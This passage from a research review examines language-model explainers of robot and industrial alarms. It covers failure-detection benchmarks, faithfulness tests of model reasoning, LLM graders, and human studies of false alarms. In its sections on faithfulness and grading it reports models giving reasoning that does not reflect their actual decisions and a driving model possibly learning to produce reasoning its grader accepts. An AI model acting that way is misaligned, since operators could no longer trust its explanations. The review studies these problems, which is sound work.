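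The method also seems badly suited to the robot in aisle 6. RONAR's total grows only when something moves more than usual, and a stalled robot moves less. Unless other things moved in front of the camera, RONAR would record no new key event until the robot reached another stage of its plan, which it might never do.

RONAR's accuracy figures do not include this loss, because Wang and colleagues always gave the model the key event at which the failure happened when they tested its explanations. An operator would see the reported explanation accuracy only if something else had already identified that event.

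A language model can also omit the cause of a failure when it writes the summary itself. In one of REFLECT's test cases, a robot tried to take an egg out of a fridge with the door shut. Liu and colleagues had a language model condense the record, and its summary included the empty gripper but not the closed door. Without that detail, a model would have to guess why the robot failed.

### Fast alarms and slow explanations

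Wang and colleagues acknowledge that RONAR is slow because it calls a language model twice for each comment. One solution is to separate the alarm from the text. *Real-Time Anomaly Detection and Reactive Planning with Large Language Models* (2024) describes a monitor whose fast part computes an anomaly score for each observation before the next one arrives. A slower part uses a language model to interpret the observation and choose from a list of interventions. The planner allows for an assumed maximum delay of *K* time steps, since a fast vehicle could hit an obstacle while the model is still running.

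In this design, the choice of intervention goes to the robot's planner, but the same arrangement could serve an operator. As with SAFE, the language model's explanation of why the score rose would be a guess, because the model receives the observation but not the calculation behind the score.

In *Guardian*, Pacaud, Garcia and colleagues (2025) trained a vision-language model of the same name to detect robot failures and measured how much longer it takes when it writes out its reasoning. The model takes 0.68 seconds to answer only whether an attempt succeeded, and 4.3 seconds if it writes its reasoning first, with accuracy only one or two percentage points higher. A warehouse robot driving at 1.5 metres per second would travel about 1 metre in the shorter time and more than 6 metres in the longer. It therefore makes sense for an urgent alarm to show the verdict first and have the model write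 the reasons afterwards, although the model may then write reasons to fit the verdict it has already given.

Engineers can also give the language model a more explicit record. Some robots run on a behaviour tree, a branching set of conditions and actions that the robot works through repeatedly. Pacaud and colleagues cite a 2025 system by Ahmad and colleagues that combines a behaviour tree with a vision-language model. When a condition in such a tree fails, the program can identify which one, so an explanation can start from a record of the failed condition. That record can still be wrong, because the plastic wrap in aisle 6 would have made a condition such as "path clear" fail too.

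### Models trained on failures

Since 2024, several groups have trained vision-language models on examples of robot failures, hoping they would recognise failures better than general models. Real failures are expensive to collect, so most groups make their own. For AHA, an early example, researchers altered the movements of simulated robots until they failed. RoboFAC's data also came mostly from simulation. In *Diagnose, Correct, and Learn from Manipulation Failures via Visual Symbols*, Zeng, Zhou and colleagues (2025) instead recorded 5,202 runs on real robots, wrote 58,128 questions and answers about them, and trained a model called ViFailback-8B.

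Pacaud and colleagues produced more than 36,000 examples for Guardian. In a simulator, they could make the gripper miss an object or stay open. For recordings of real robots, they changed the instruction, so that a successful attempt at one task became a failed attempt at another. They also replaced the final image with the first one, as if the robot had done nothing.

A larger model wrote the reasoning texts that Guardian was trained on, and it already had the reason for each failure when it wrote them. It could therefore give a plausible line of reasoning for every training example, including those where the images alone might not have been enough to find the reason. This doesn't make Guardian's own reasoning texts false.

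On three sets of real-robot tests outside its training data, Guardian's yes-or-no answers were correct at least as often as those of the other models that Pacaud and colleagues tried.

| Model | RoboFail, execution | RoboFail, planning | UR5-Fail, execution | UR5-Fail, planning | RoboVQA, execution |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Guardian | 0.86 | 0.70 | 0.77 | 0.89 | 0.85 |
| GPT-4o | 0.80 | 0.67 | 0.77 | 0.85 | 0.79 |

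Pacaud and colleagues quote a score of 0.64 for AHA on RoboFail's execution failures, taken from AHA's own paper. Their own dataset, UR5-Fail, contains unscripted failures by a robot arm. On that dataset, Guardian was no better at judging execution than GPT-4o, a general-purpose model from 2024.

Guardian flagged 76% of failed executions and 9% of successful ones across four test sets, two of which were built the same way as its training data. Failed executions were therefore about 8.4 times as likely to be flagged as successful ones. If Guardian performed equally well on the warehouse detector's alarms, a "failure" verdict would raise the chance of a real failure from 15% to 61%, well above the operator's threshold of 25%.

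A broader test suggests that it would do much worse. *FailBench* (Navasardyan, Danielyan and Davtyan, 2026) collected 2,197 attempts by robot arms from 14 public sources and asked 13 models whether each attempt had succeeded. It reports balanced accuracy, the average of a model's accuracy on failures and on successes, so a model that guesses or always gives the same answer scores 0.5. Gemini 3 Flash scored highest, at 0.77, followed by Gemma-4-31B at 0.75. Both are general models with no special training in robotics.

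The specialised models did worse than most of the general ones. They even did slightly worse than the models they had started out as:

| Model | Before failure training | After failure training |
|---|---|---|
| Guardian | 0.629 | 0.627 |
| RoboReward-8B | 0.675 | 0.619 |
| ViFailback-8B | 0.675 | 0.587 |
| RoboFAC-7B | 0.555 | 0.514 |
| FailSense-Calvin-3B | 0.506 | 0.503 |

The most likely reason is that the models learned to recognise the particular failures in their training data. Guardian beat its predecessor on the two sources that Pacaud and colleagues made themselves. On the other eleven sources that Navasardyan and colleagues could score this way, Guardian got 0.596 and its predecessor got 0.639.

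The difference between these scores can determine whether an operator should walk to the aisle to check an alarm. If a model makes both kinds of mistake equally often, a balanced accuracy of 0.77 gives a likelihood ratio of about 3.3, and a "failure" verdict raises the chance that the warehouse alarm is real from 15% to 38%. A balanced accuracy of 0.63 gives a ratio of about 1.7, just below the 1.8 needed to justify the walk.

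Even the best models do poorly on small details. In a set of assembly tasks where success depended on whether parts had made contact, no model scored above 0.60. Navasardyan and colleagues raised Gemini's average by 2.3 points by cropping the video to the relevant portion, which corrected 223 answers but made 160 correct ones wrong. Operators are likely to have the same difficulty, so an explanation that a part "did not click into place" is hard to check with the camera.

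These results may understate what is possible. *FailBench* did not test the newest general models, such as Gemini 4 Argon and Claude Opus 5.5, which *On Agentic Manipulation Policies* (2026) uses to control robots. It also gave models only the video and the instruction, although four of its sources include sound or force readings.

### The missing false alarms

Most test sets properly cover either detecting failures or explaining them, but not both. An operator needs an explainer that can do both, because 85% of the warehouse detector's alarms are false, and the right explanation for a false alarm is that nothing has failed. The table shows how many failures and successes the main test sets contain.

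| Test set | Failures | Successes | What the model has to do |
|---|---|---|---|
| RoboFail | 130 | 0 | Explain, locate and correct |
| RONAR's home runs | 73 or 76 | No explanations tested | Predict, locate, explain and suggest a remedy |
| RoboFAC (real robot) | 960 | 244 | Detect, locate, explain and correct |
| ViFailback | 445 | 55 | Diagnose and correct |
| UR5-Fail (execution) | 71 | 69 | Detect |
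| *FailBench* | 1,176 | 1,021 | Detect |

RoboFail cannot test false alarms, and REFLECT's final question assumes that the robot failed. Once GPT-4 has confirmed that the robot achieved every subgoal, REFLECT prompts it with "what's wrong with the robot plan that caused the robot to fail?" If a successful run had set off a false alarm, GPT-4 would probably still find fault with the plan.

Telling a language model that a run has failed appears to help it a great deal. REFLECT, which had this information and used the older GPT-4, correctly explained 22 of RoboFail's 30 real failures. Navasardyan and colleagues showed the same 30 runs to Gemini 3 Flash without telling it the outcome, and asked whether the robot had succeeded. It recognised only 12 of them as failures, and 17 in a later test with different settings. The comparison is rough because REFLECT also had sound and the robot's plan.

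A test set with few successes has the opposite problem, as it rewards models that always answer "failure". On ViFailback's test set, such a model would score 89%. RoboFAC-7B has a self-reported accuracy of 80.6% on a set where 79.7% of the runs are failures. When Navasardyan and colleagues tested it on 30 failures and 30 successes from the same source, it answered "failure" for all the failures and 28 of the successes, so an operator would learn almost nothing from its verdict.

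*KITE* (2026), a system that gives a general model selected frames and a view of the scene from above, also uses RoboFAC for its tests. RoboFAC has separate questions for detecting and explaining a failure, so a high score for explanations does not necessarily mean that the model would recognize a false alarm. *LabRobFail* (2026), which covers robots in chemistry laboratories, likewise tests whether a model can detect a failure before testing whether it can identify the type, the risk and a correction. Its design suits an operator better than most, since a spilled solvent and a crooked test tube may need very different responses.

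Other researchers measure recovery instead of explaining failures. *FailSafe* (2025) pairs simulated failures with corrective movements. Its model raised the success rates of three robot control models by up to 22.6% on average. A robot can recover without anybody knowing why it failed, so this result is weak evidence of whether an explanation would be correct.

Recovery tests can at least show how much harm false alarms do. Pacaud and colleagues had a vision-language model check a real robot arm's work and make the arm try again when the model reported a failure. In 60 runs without interference, the arm succeeded 34 times with no checker, 28 times with a checker that had no failure training, and 44 times with Guardian. The untrained checker apparently disturbed runs that would have gone well. When people moved or swapped objects during the task, the arm succeeded in 9 of 60 runs with no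 checker, 25 with the untrained checker, and 38 with Guardian. As with any alarm, the untrained checker's usefulness depended on how often things went wrong.

Some recorded failures are not the robot's fault. *On Agentic Manipulation Policies* examined every failed run of two robot controllers in a simulated benchmark. The benchmark itself caused 256 of the 379 recorded failures. A system that assumes the robot is at fault would have to invent a reason for each of those 256.

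Even test sets with plenty of successes, such as *FailBench*, don't give the likelihood ratio among alarms, because their successes are mostly ordinary runs that didn't set off a detector. To measure that ratio, researchers would need to run a detector on normal work, collect its true and false alarms, and ask the language model to explain all of them without revealing which are which. They could then count how often it describes a failure that didn't happen, but none of these test sets does this.

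## Tests of whether the explanations are true

Most tests of failure explanations, including REFLECT's, compare the explanation with a cause that a person wrote down. These tests measure accuracy but not faithfulness, because an explanation can match the written cause without naming the real one.

An explanation may match the labeled cause by luck. If pallets cause 60% of the stops in a warehouse, a model that names a pallet every time will score 60% without using the log. The label can also name a real event that was not the cause. For example, a robot might clip a shelf a minute before a worn bearing jams its wheel. Someone who reviews the video will probably record the collision as the cause, and a model that names the collision will then be scored as correct.

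An explanation can also be faithful when the alarm is false. For example, "The alarm sounded because the robot stood still for longer than in any successful run" may correctly state why the alarm sounded even though the robot had not failed.

A model that guesses the most common cause of failure keeps its score only while that cause remains common, and an operator probably needs an explanation most when something unusual has happened. Tests of faithfulness therefore change the model's input or use an agent whose real reasons the researchers already know.

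### Changing the input

Foutter, Cercola and colleagues (2026), in *Do Vision-Language-Action Models Mean What They Say?*, studied driving models that write out their reasoning before they plan a path. They separate functional reasoning, which improves the driving, from faithful reasoning, which reflects how the model chose the path. In the ideal test, an experimenter overwrites part of the reasoning. If the text says "keep lane" and the experimenter changes it to "turn right", a model that acts on its reasoning should turn right, whatever the camera shows. In symbols, with *o* for the camera image, *z*₁ to *z*_K for the steps of the reasoning and *a* for the action,

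p(a | do(zₖ = zₖ′), o, earlier steps) = E[p(a | z_K)]

where *do* means that the experimenter sets step *k* to a new value, and the average E runs over the later steps that follow from that value. The image and the earlier steps appear only on the left, so they must have no other route to the action.

Foutter and colleagues consider this test impractical for training, so they use a weaker one with five checks. The description must match the scene, the justification must follow from the description, the stated manoeuvre must follow from the justification, and the planned path must fit both the manoeuvre and the justification. A faithful model passes all five checks, but so can an unfaithful one that writes a consistent story and chooses its path in some other way.

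Changing the scene is a more direct test. *Step-Level Visual Grounding Faithfulness Predicts Out-of-Distribution Generalization in Long-Horizon Vision-Language Models* (Rahman et al., 2026) also defines faithfulness partly by whether a model's behaviour changes when the visual evidence does. Foutter and colleagues used Gemini 3.1 Pro to add a hazard, such as a fire on the road or a falling cyclist, to each of 66 driving scenes. The model they had trained to be consistent changed its path appropriately in 31.8% of the scenes and its reasoning in 18.2%. The reasoning correctly accounted for the new path in only 7.6% of the scenes, so about three-quarters of the appropriate path changes lacked a correct explanation.

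Alpamayo 1.5, an openly available driving model, scored 4.6% on the same measure. The two percentages correspond to about five and three scenes respectively, so they are weak evidence that training for consistency helped. None of the models had been trained on AI-generated images, and this may also have lowered all the scores.

Other researchers remove parts of the input. In *Large Language Models as Explainable Cyberattack Detectors for Energy Industrial Control Systems*, Kong, Youssef and colleagues (2026) used GPT-4o to monitor Modbus, a protocol that industrial machines use to exchange readings and commands. Their program reduces each message to six short fields, including direction, function code and time since the previous message. GPT-4o labels the message "normal" or "critical". In a second call, GPT-4o receives the message and its label and copies out the fields that support the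 label.

Kong and colleagues then ran the detector again on altered messages:

| Change to the message | Result |
|---|---|
| Keep only the cited fields | Same label in 95.64% of cases |
| Remove the cited fields | Label flips in 73.15% of cases |
| Remove them from "critical" messages | Label flips in 95.27% of cases |
| Remove them from "normal" messages | Label flips in 44.19% of cases |
| Make the single edit that GPT-4o suggested to flip the label | Label flips in 23.43% of cases |

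For alarms, the cited fields evidently mattered to the decision. For "normal" messages, removing the cited fields left the label unchanged more than half the time. This may be because a message can look normal just because nothing in it is suspicious, so no particular field has to support the label. The reasons for a "normal" label are therefore harder to test than the reasons for an alarm. The last row shows the weakest result. Statements such as "with function code 3 instead of 129, this message would have been normal" would be true less than a quarter of the time.

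Kong and colleagues do not report what happens when they remove the same number of uncited fields. There are only six fields, so removing any three might change many labels. Their results also concern only the detector's own decision. GPT-4o was right about 98% of the time on both datasets, and most of its mistakes were false alarms. If it cited exactly the fields that had led it to a false alarm, its explanation would still pass every test in the table. Kong and colleagues therefore describe the records as audit signals, not as full explanations for people.

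### Hiding the name of the task

A language model may know so much about a task that it can explain a failure without using the record. Suntharamoorthy, Betten and colleagues tested this in *Do LLMs Explain or Remember?*, an August 2026 workshop paper, using Lunar Lander, a simple game that researchers have used for years to train agents. The agent has to land a spacecraft between two markers by firing one of three engines or none. Eight numbers describe the spacecraft's state at each step, including its position, speed and angle.

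One study used 44 failed landings from Lunar Lander and 47 failures from Frozen Lake, a game in which the agent crosses a slippery grid with holes in it. GPT-5, Llama 3.2 and DeepSeek-R1 explained each failure twice, once with a short prompt and once with a long prompt that included the game's documentation, for a total of 546 explanations. For Lunar Lander, the models received the state, action and reward at each of the last 50 steps. In one example, the craft tilted from about 29 degrees to 118 degrees over these steps and was still firing its main engine at the end.

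For the disguised version, the researchers removed every mention of Lunar Lander and reversed the order of the values in the state. Each model explained the 44 failed landings again, which added 132 explanations. GPT-5 then graded all the explanations on six qualities, including correctness, judged against an explanation written by a person.

When the game was disguised, the explanations from GPT-5 and Llama 3.2 became less correct, but they scored as well as or better than before on the other five qualities, such as helpfulness and conciseness. DeepSeek-R1's explanations improved on all six qualities. Suntharamoorthy and colleagues consider this consistent with GPT-5 and Llama 3.2 relying on memorized information about the game, and with DeepSeek-R1 relying more on the data. They also found the differences fairly modest, and acknowledge that their disguise may not have hidden the game completely.

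Correctness may also have fallen because the name of the game tells a model what the numbers mean and what counts as a crash. Without that information, a model may do worse even if it never recited a remembered answer. Researchers could separate this effect from recall by changing the rules of the game so that the remembered cause is wrong. When the game was disguised, two of the models gave explanations that seemed more helpful but were wrong more often, which is the more worrying result for an operator.

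Documentation did not help much either. The long prompts lowered the average score on every quality, mainly conciseness and following instructions, although Llama 3.2's correctness score rose with the documentation. These scores measure whether the text describes the crash correctly. An explanation that the craft "lost control of its angle" can be accurate without revealing why the agent kept firing its main engine.

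### Comparing with a known mechanism

Researchers who wrote an agent's rules themselves can check its reasons directly. Zhang, Guo and colleagues (2025) did this in *Model-Agnostic Policy Explanations with Large Language Models*, using a simulated rescue mission on a grid of 20 rooms where an engineer clears rubble and a medic rescues victims. Under the "Rescue" strategy, the agents deal with rubble and victims as they find them. Under "Search", they explore every room first. Under "Fixed", they follow a set route and ignore everything else.

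Their method puts a simpler model, called a surrogate, between the agent and the language model. It works in three steps:

1. A program watches what the agent does in many situations and builds a decision tree, a branching series of yes-or-no conditions that imitates the agent's choices.
2. For the action in question, the program follows the tree from top to bottom and records each condition on the way, such as "room (3, 4) contains rubble".
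3. The language model receives these conditions as sentences, with a description of the task and a few sample explanations, and writes its own explanation.

The conditions limit which reasons the language model can plausibly give. If the path to the engineer's move checks only whether rooms have been explored, rubble probably did not prompt the move, even if there is some in the next room.

Zhang and colleagues compared this with giving GPT-4 either examples of the agent's past behaviour or only the current situation. The most informative cases were ambiguous ones, in which a Search agent and a Rescue agent would make the same move now but different moves next. The table shows how often the explanation identified the right strategy. For each figure in the first two rows, a human expert scored 20 explanations.

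| Agent's real strategy | Decision path | Past behaviour | Current situation only |
|---|---|---|---|
| Rescue, ambiguous cases | 90% | 60% | 70% |
| Search, ambiguous cases | 90% | 0% | 0% |
| Fixed route | 80% | 5% | 0% |

GPT-4 assumed that an agent on a rescue mission would try to rescue people, so when it had no information about the agent's behaviour, it was right for 70% of the Rescue agents and none of the Search agents. Anyone who tested it only on Rescue agents would have concluded that it explained them fairly well.

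The decision path corrected this assumption, but the explanations were less reliable on details. In the ambiguous Search cases, they identified the agent's exact goal only 35% of the time. A comparable error in the warehouse would be recognizing that a robot is looking for a free route but naming the wrong aisle.

A correct prediction does not prove that the explanation behind it is right. When GPT-4 had examples of a Fixed agent's past moves, it predicted the next move correctly 65% of the time but never identified the reason for the move. It made its predictions by continuing the agent's pattern of moving north and south.

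Zhang and colleagues also counted hallucinations, meaning false information that an explanation presents as fact. Explanations based on the decision path had far fewer than the other two kinds. Giving GPT-4 examples of past behaviour sometimes led to more hallucinations than giving it no information about behaviour, apparently because it answered more cautiously when it had less information. The hallucination rate did not correlate significantly with how well GPT-4 predicted the next action.

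The surrogate has its own errors. In the rescue mission, the trees selected the same action as the agent between 83% and 100% of the time, depending on the role and strategy, but in two other games the figures were only 78% and 75%. The system explains an action only when the tree's choice matches the agent's, but the two may select it for different reasons. Zhang and colleagues acknowledge that the tree is not guaranteed to match the agent's actual decision process. Decision trees also need structured inputs, so this version would not work on a robot's camera images.

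One alternative is to translate the policy's activations, the numbers it computes in choosing an action, into words. Zhang and colleagues report that asking language models to interpret the internal values of other models has had limited success in explaining agents. Such a translation would also need checking, because it might correctly describe information in the network that plays no part in the decision. If it reads "obstacle ahead", engineers could alter the activations that it interprets as an obstacle and see whether the robot still stops.

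### Could participants use the explanations and spot the errors?

Zhang and colleagues also recruited 29 participants, mostly university students. The participants watched animations of an agent without knowing its strategy, predicted its next move, read an explanation and predicted again. The explanations came from the decision path, from examples of past behaviour, from a template that listed the conditions on the path, or from a human expert.

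Participants predicted best with the decision-path and expert explanations. The decision-path explanations raised the odds of a correct prediction by factors of 4.0, 14.2 and 18.1 compared with no explanation, the template explanations and the past-behaviour explanations, but the paper's main text and appendix disagree about which factor belongs to which comparison. The difference between the decision-path and expert explanations was not significant, but only 16 pairs of answers differed, which is too few to show that the two are equally good.

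Participants' preferences were a poor guide to which explanations helped. They rated explanations based on past behaviour about as helpful as those based on the decision path, although they predicted much worse with the former. In interviews, some said they liked an explanation even though they recognised that it did not fit the agent's strategy, because it could have been true of a different agent.

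Participants also marked statements they thought were false. Their marks had no significant relation to the real hallucinations, and Zhang and colleagues conclude that people cannot reliably detect hallucinations. However, the estimate is too imprecise to show whether participants were unable to spot them or quite good at it. The estimated odds ratio is 1.62, where 1 would mean no ability to detect hallucinations, and its standard error implies a 95% range from about 0.26 to 10.

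### Leaving the diagnosis to another tool

An engineer can avoid some confabulated explanations by having a program other than the language model make the diagnosis. In *Integrating LLMs for Explainable Fault Diagnosis in Complex Systems*, Dave, Nguyen and Vilim (2024) connected GPT-4 to PRO-AID, a program that diagnoses faults in industrial plants using equations from physics. In a heat exchanger, for example, the heat that one stream loses should equal the heat that the other gains. When sensor readings no longer satisfy such an equation, something it depends on must be faulty. Each fault causes a particular set of equations to fail, so PRO-AID can identify the fault from the equations that failed.

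One test used a loop that purifies liquid sodium. Operators added 10°C to the readings of one temperature sensor, and about a minute later five equations stopped balancing. Only one fault on PRO-AID's list matched those five. GPT-4 reported the right sensor and listed the equations and the sensors each one used, so an operator could check the logic.

This design prevents GPT-4 from inventing a diagnosis as long as GPT-4 only repeats PRO-AID's findings. The diagnosis can still be wrong if the real fault is missing from PRO-AID's list or if the equations describe the plant badly. GPT-4 also makes some judgements of its own. When asked about a healthy sensor, it noted that the readings were rising and "becoming less consistent over time", then concluded that the sensor was working normally. The conclusion was correct, but the observations hardly support it. Dave and colleagues demonstrated the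 system on only one fault, so they have no error rate.

AXIS, a tool for industrial control systems that Dutta (2025) built for a master's dissertation of the same name, leaves more to the language model. When an anomaly detector for a water treatment plant raises an alarm, three statistical methods score how much each component contributed to it. AXIS looks up the highest-scoring component in the plant's documentation, finds matching techniques in a catalogue of known cyberattacks, and has GPT-4o mini infer the causes and likely consequences and suggest a response.

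Dutta scored explanations of eight attacks from 0 to 2 on three qualities, and compared AXIS with a simpler version that did not filter the documents. For naming the right kind of attack, the simpler version scored 0.75 and AXIS scored 1.875. The difference was smaller for the physical consequences, where the simpler version scored 1.00 and AXIS scored 1.25. He chose these eight attacks because the statistical methods had identified the right component in each, so the scores don't measure how AXIS performs when those methods fail to do so.

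Dutta tested that on a ninth attack. The attacker had manipulated two chemical sensors, whose readings rose by 80% and 87%, but the statistical methods selected a third sensor, whose reading had fallen by 0.01%. GPT-4o mini explained the alarm as a "transient issue or a minor disturbance" in that sensor and missed the attack. When he gave it the three highest-scoring components instead of one, it identified the two large changes as the main problem. The wrong explanation included the 0.01% figure, so a careful operator might have wondered why such a small change had set off an alarm.

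AXIS would probably also misjudge false alarms. It is instructed to base root causes on the catalogue of attacks, so it could easily blame a hacker for a fault caused by a worn pump. Six people with little or no experience of industrial systems rated its explanations an average of 5 out of 5 for trustworthiness, compared with 3.5 for the simpler version. That rating is high given that AXIS scored 1.25 out of 2 on physical consequences across the eight attacks.

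The industrial network detector of Kong and colleagues gives the language model even more responsibility, since GPT-4o both raises the alarm and explains it.

| Design | Errors it removes or reduces | Errors it keeps |
|---|---|---|
| PRO-AID with GPT-4 | Invented diagnoses | Faults that the equations do not cover, and GPT-4's own misreadings of sensor data |
| Decision tree with a language model | Strategies that the model assumes by default | Trees that match the action for a different reason, and wrong details |
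| AXIS | Wrong facts about components and attack techniques | A wrong component from the statistical methods, and guessed causes |
| GPT-4o as network detector | Quotations of fields that are not in the message | Wrong labels, and cited fields that did not affect the label |

In the warehouse, the PRO-AID approach would suit faults with a clear physical signature, such as a motor that draws full current while its wheel isn't turning. Writing equations for everything that can block an aisle would be much harder.

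### Language models as graders

Several of these studies used language models to grade explanations because human graders are slow and expensive. In the Lunar Lander study, GPT-5 graded its own explanations and those of the other models. Suntharamoorthy and colleagues warn that models may favour their own output, which makes GPT-5's small lead over DeepSeek-R1 hard to interpret. One of the researchers read all the graded explanations and found the grades mostly reliable, but nobody repeated the check independently.

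Grading instructions can also fail to penalize confabulation. Zhang and colleagues used GPT-4o to rank explanations against a list of true facts about the agent. Their definition of correctness allowed extra information as long as it did not contradict those facts, so an explanation could include an invented reason and still rank first for correctness.

Foutter and colleagues checked their grader more carefully. Four people judged the five links in 100 pieces of driving reasoning, and Gemini agreed with the majority in 87% to 95% of cases, depending on the link. Agreement looks weaker when measured by Cohen's kappa, which corrects for agreement by chance (0 is chance level and 1 is perfect agreement). Gemini's average kappa with individual annotators was 0.39 on whether the justification followed from the description of the scene, and the annotators' average with each other was only 0.53.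 People often disagree about whether a reason follows from what a robot saw, even though this is central to a failure explanation.

Using the same grader for training and testing is another problem. Foutter and colleagues trained a small model on Gemini's judgements, used it to reward their driving model for consistent reasoning, and then had Gemini grade the results. All five links held in 61.4% of cases, compared with 43.4% for a model trained only to plan accurate paths. Some of this gain could come from the driving model learning to produce reasoning that Gemini accepts.

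A grader that sees only the robot's record also shares the record's errors. The log from aisle 6 listed the plastic wrap as an obstacle, so a second language model that read only that log would probably accept the explanation about the pallet.

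## Experiments on alarms that come with reasons

Even an accurate and faithful explanation is useless if it doesn't improve what the operator does. Psychologists began studying how people respond to unreliable alarms decades before language models could explain an alarm. In some of their experiments, the alarm came with more information, such as a likelihood, the data behind the alarm, or a sentence about what a robot had sensed. Most participants were students or recruited online, and the machines were simulated.

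### What false alarms and misses do

In the joystick experiment by Dixon and colleagues, the students could check every alarm by reading the gauge themselves. Students whose aid gave 32 false alarms responded to 93% of its real alarms and only 35% of its false ones. After a real alarm, they took 1.7 seconds to report the failure, compared with 0.4 seconds for students with a perfect aid and 0.9 seconds for students with no aid. Dixon and colleagues infer that these students were slower because they double-checked the gauge before agreeing with the aid.

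Another group had an aid that missed 32 of the 40 failures but never gave a false alarm. These students responded to every alarm, in 0.4 seconds on average, and caught 95% of the failures that the aid missed. They were not detectably worse at finding failures than students with no aid. False alarms did more harm than misses in this experiment, perhaps because they are easier to notice. A student could see at once that an alarm was false, but might not learn of a miss until the trial ended.

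### The 70% rule

Wickens and Dixon proposed in 2007 that an aid must be right about 70% of the time to be worth having. They collected 35 comparisons from 16 studies and scored each from −2 to 2, depending on whether people did significantly worse or better with the aid than without it. A line fitted to these scores crossed zero at a reliability of 70%, with a 95% confidence interval from 63% to 77%.

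Rein, Masalonis and colleagues (2012), in *Separation Management*, repeated the analysis for the US Federal Aviation Administration, using effect sizes instead of scores. Effect sizes measure how large a difference is and do not depend on how many people took part. With 34 comparisons from 12 studies, the line crossed zero at 65%, but the confidence interval ran from 39% to 72%. Only two of the 12 studies found that an aid did any harm, and without them there would be no crossing point to estimate. Both came from the same research group, and one was the published version of the joystick experiment.

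An alarm that is right less than 70% of the time can also be useful. Onnasch, Ruff and Manzey (2014), in *Operators' adaptation to imperfect automation*, found that people did better with an alarm that was right 68.75% of the time than with no alarm, although it took up attention and hurt their performance on other tasks. Its errors were misses, which may be why it still helped.

The rule is easy to misapply to robots, because "reliability" here means the share of all cases that the aid gets right, including those where it correctly raises no alarm. The warehouse detector is right in 9,495 of 10,000 deliveries (95%), so it passes the 70% test, even though only 15% of its alarms are real and a detector that never raised an alarm would score 99%.

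Rein and colleagues had the same problem when assessing software that warns air traffic controllers that two aircraft may come too close. The software exceeded 65% when they counted many aircraft pairs it had correctly ignored, but fell short when they counted none. They found no reliable relationship between an aid's positive predictive value and its benefit, but they had only 30 comparisons from very different tasks, so a relationship could easily exist.

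### Responding to some alarms and not others

An operator who can't check alarms does best by responding to all of them if the chance that an alarm is real exceeds the operator's threshold, and to none otherwise. But Bliss, Gilson and Deaton (1995), in *Human Probability Matching Behaviour In Response To Alarms Of Varying Reliability*, found that about 90% of their participants matched their response rate to the share of alarms they expected to be real. Only about 10% responded to all or none.

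This habit, called probability matching, performs poorly. A warehouse operator who answered a random 15% of the 585 alarms would make about 74 needless trips and miss about 76 of the 90 real failures. If a miss is three times as bad as a needless trip, these errors are equivalent to about 304 needless trips, compared with 270 for dismissing every alarm. If a miss is ten times as bad, they are equivalent to about 840, compared with 495 for answering every alarm.

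Manzey, Gérard and Wiczorek (2014), in *Decision-making and response strategies in interaction with alarms*, studied how people respond to alarms in four experiments with 256 participants. Each participant played the operator of a chemical plant, doing mental arithmetic to order supplies while an alarm system inspected containers of the finished product. The system caught 80% of the bad containers and raised false alarms for 40% of the good ones. The researchers varied the share of bad containers between groups, so that 10%, 30%, 50%, 70% or 90% of the alarms were real. Participants practised on 100 containers with feedback, and then the researchers told them exactly how often the alarms were right.

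In the first experiment, the 56 participants had no way to check an alarm. Of the 21 participants for whom 70% or 90% of alarms were real, 16 responded to nearly all of them. Of the 35 for whom half or fewer were real, 16 ignored more than 90% of the alarms, 16 responded to some and ignored others, and three responded to nearly all. Responding to nearly all or nearly none of the alarms was much more common than Bliss and colleagues had found, possibly because these participants knew how likely an alarm was to be real.

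Participants in this experiment were usually right to ignore alarms in this way, although the behavior is often called the "cry-wolf" effect and treated as a failure of the operator. Missing a bad container and reworking a good one carried the same penalty, and ignoring false alarms left more time for the arithmetic. Manzey and colleagues conclude that when alarms are right more than half the time and nobody can check them, people respond to nearly all of them, so a machine might as well respond instead.

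The experiment also supports Meyer's idea that false alarms affect only compliance and misses affect only reliance. As long as at least 86% of the system's silences were correct, participants relied on them, however many of its alarms were false. Dixon and colleagues had found that false alarms also reduce reliance. Manzey and colleagues did not design their experiments to settle the question, and they varied false alarms and misses together. Whether false alarms reduce reliance probably depends on the task.

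### Graded alarms

The smallest addition to an alarm is a statement of how likely it is to be real. Sorkin, Kantowitz and Kantowitz proposed these likelihood alarms in 1988. A typical version has two levels, such as an amber warning for a possible failure and a red alarm for a probable one.

Suppose the warehouse detector had a second, higher threshold and showed alarms above it in red and the rest in amber. If 60 of its 90 real alarms and 60 of its 495 false ones were red, a red alarm would be right half the time and an amber one about 6% of the time. An operator who checks only alarms with at least a 25% chance of being real would walk to the aisle for red alarms only, for a total loss of 150. The loss is 270 if the operator dismisses every alarm, and 153 if the operator follows the language model's text with a likelihood ratio of 4. In this example, a second colour would therefore help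 about as much as a fairly good explanation, and the operator wouldn't have to wait for it.

People with two-level alarms seem to use the levels as intended. In experiments, they generally responded to more true alarms and fewer false ones than people with ordinary alarms, especially when they had a lot of other work. This suggests that tests of failure explanations should compare them with graded alarms as well as ordinary ones. Otherwise, an explanation could appear to help only because words such as "probably" or "severe" gave operators information already in the score.

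The 0.87 on the warehouse screen does not give the chance of a real failure under working conditions, so it is not a likelihood alarm.

Wiczorek, Balaud and Manzey, in *Investigating benefits of likelihood alarm systems in presence of alarm validity information*, describe graded alarms and access to the underlying data as two ways to keep operators from ignoring alarms after too many false ones. Unlike access to the data, a graded alarm still leaves the operator guessing about the individual case.

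### When people can check the data

In their second experiment, Manzey and colleagues let 80 new participants check any container before deciding. A check took about eight seconds and always gave the right answer, but participants could not do arithmetic during it.

This almost eliminated the cry-wolf effect. Checking was the most common response to an alarm in every group except the one where 90% of alarms were real. Even when 90% of alarms were false, participants checked almost every alarm, and nobody ignored more than 90% of them. As a result, the group with only 10% real alarms made the most accurate decisions, responding correctly to 98% of alarms. The group with 70% real alarms responded correctly to 82%, because they trusted more alarms without checking.

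Participants probably checked too much. A correct decision earned two points and a wrong one lost two, so ignoring an alarm with a 10% chance of being real lowered the score by 0.4 points on average, compared with a correct decision. At the pace of the first experiment, participants earned a little over one point in eight seconds of arithmetic. In the groups where at most half the alarms were real, participants completed about 61 orders per block, compared with 75 when they had no way to check.

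Participants were also inconsistent about risk. When 90% of alarms were real, they often accepted a 10% chance of reworking a good container, but when 10% were real, they would not accept the same chance of letting a bad one through, though both errors affected their pay equally. Manzey and colleagues suggest that participants considered missing a bad container worse, perhaps because they were playing the role of plant operators, or that people find it easier to tolerate a mistake made by following an alarm than one made by ignoring it.

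The last two experiments tested what makes people stop checking alarms. In one, a check took about 14 seconds instead of eight, and participants checked only slightly less often. In the other, participants had a third task, operating valves to replace coolant, which changed their behaviour much more. They ignored most alarms when 10% were real and accepted most without checking when 70% were real. Checking remained the most common response only when 30% or 50% were real.

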